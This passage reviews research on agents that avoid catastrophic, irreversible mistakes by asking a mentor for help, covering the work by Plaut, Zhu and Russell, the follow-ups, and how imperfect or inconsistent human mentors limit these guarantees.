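In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) focus on irreparable mistakes. Most theories of learning require only that the average loss per step shrink toward zero, which allows an occasional disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead consider an agent with a mentor it can ask for help, and compare their chances of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent mostly follows a policy learned from the mentor's choices, but asks when its situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is about to take.

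It can be proved that, in general, an agent that asks only rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. But the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their task well.

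Both results allow an imperfect mentor, because they guarantee only that the agent's performance approaches the mentor's. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The mentor, and an agent that matched it, would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. If the chance at each step were 1 in 100,000, they would have a 99 percent chance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually. They think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

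None of the studies covered here measured how often people cause a catastrophe when they choose the actions themselves, so the testers' 86 percent miss rate can't simply be applied to these guarantees. Inconsistency is a more direct problem, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor always chooses the same action in the same situation, while people who repeated their comparisons of AI answers three days later made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor who chooses partly at random, but not one who causes the disaster the agent is supposed to avoid.

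The kind of error matters as well as the rate, because a misconception that people share is more dangerous in a mentor than an occasional lapse. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated agents that learn from experts' results. An expert who chose at random among the wrong actions was, at worst, no help to the agent. An expert whose choices consistently suited a different world from the agent's could leave the agent worse off than having no expert.

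An agent can learn even from an expert who always fails, provided the agent can recover from its own mistakes. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The expert planned a short route without accounting for slipping, and never got across. The agent followed the general route but learned to keep away from the holes, and got across in 98.5 percent of attempts. Falling into a hole only ended that attempt, so the agent could learn from its falls. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which an agent can improve on its mentor even if some mistakes are permanent. The mentor may often choose badly, but must never choose an unsafe action.
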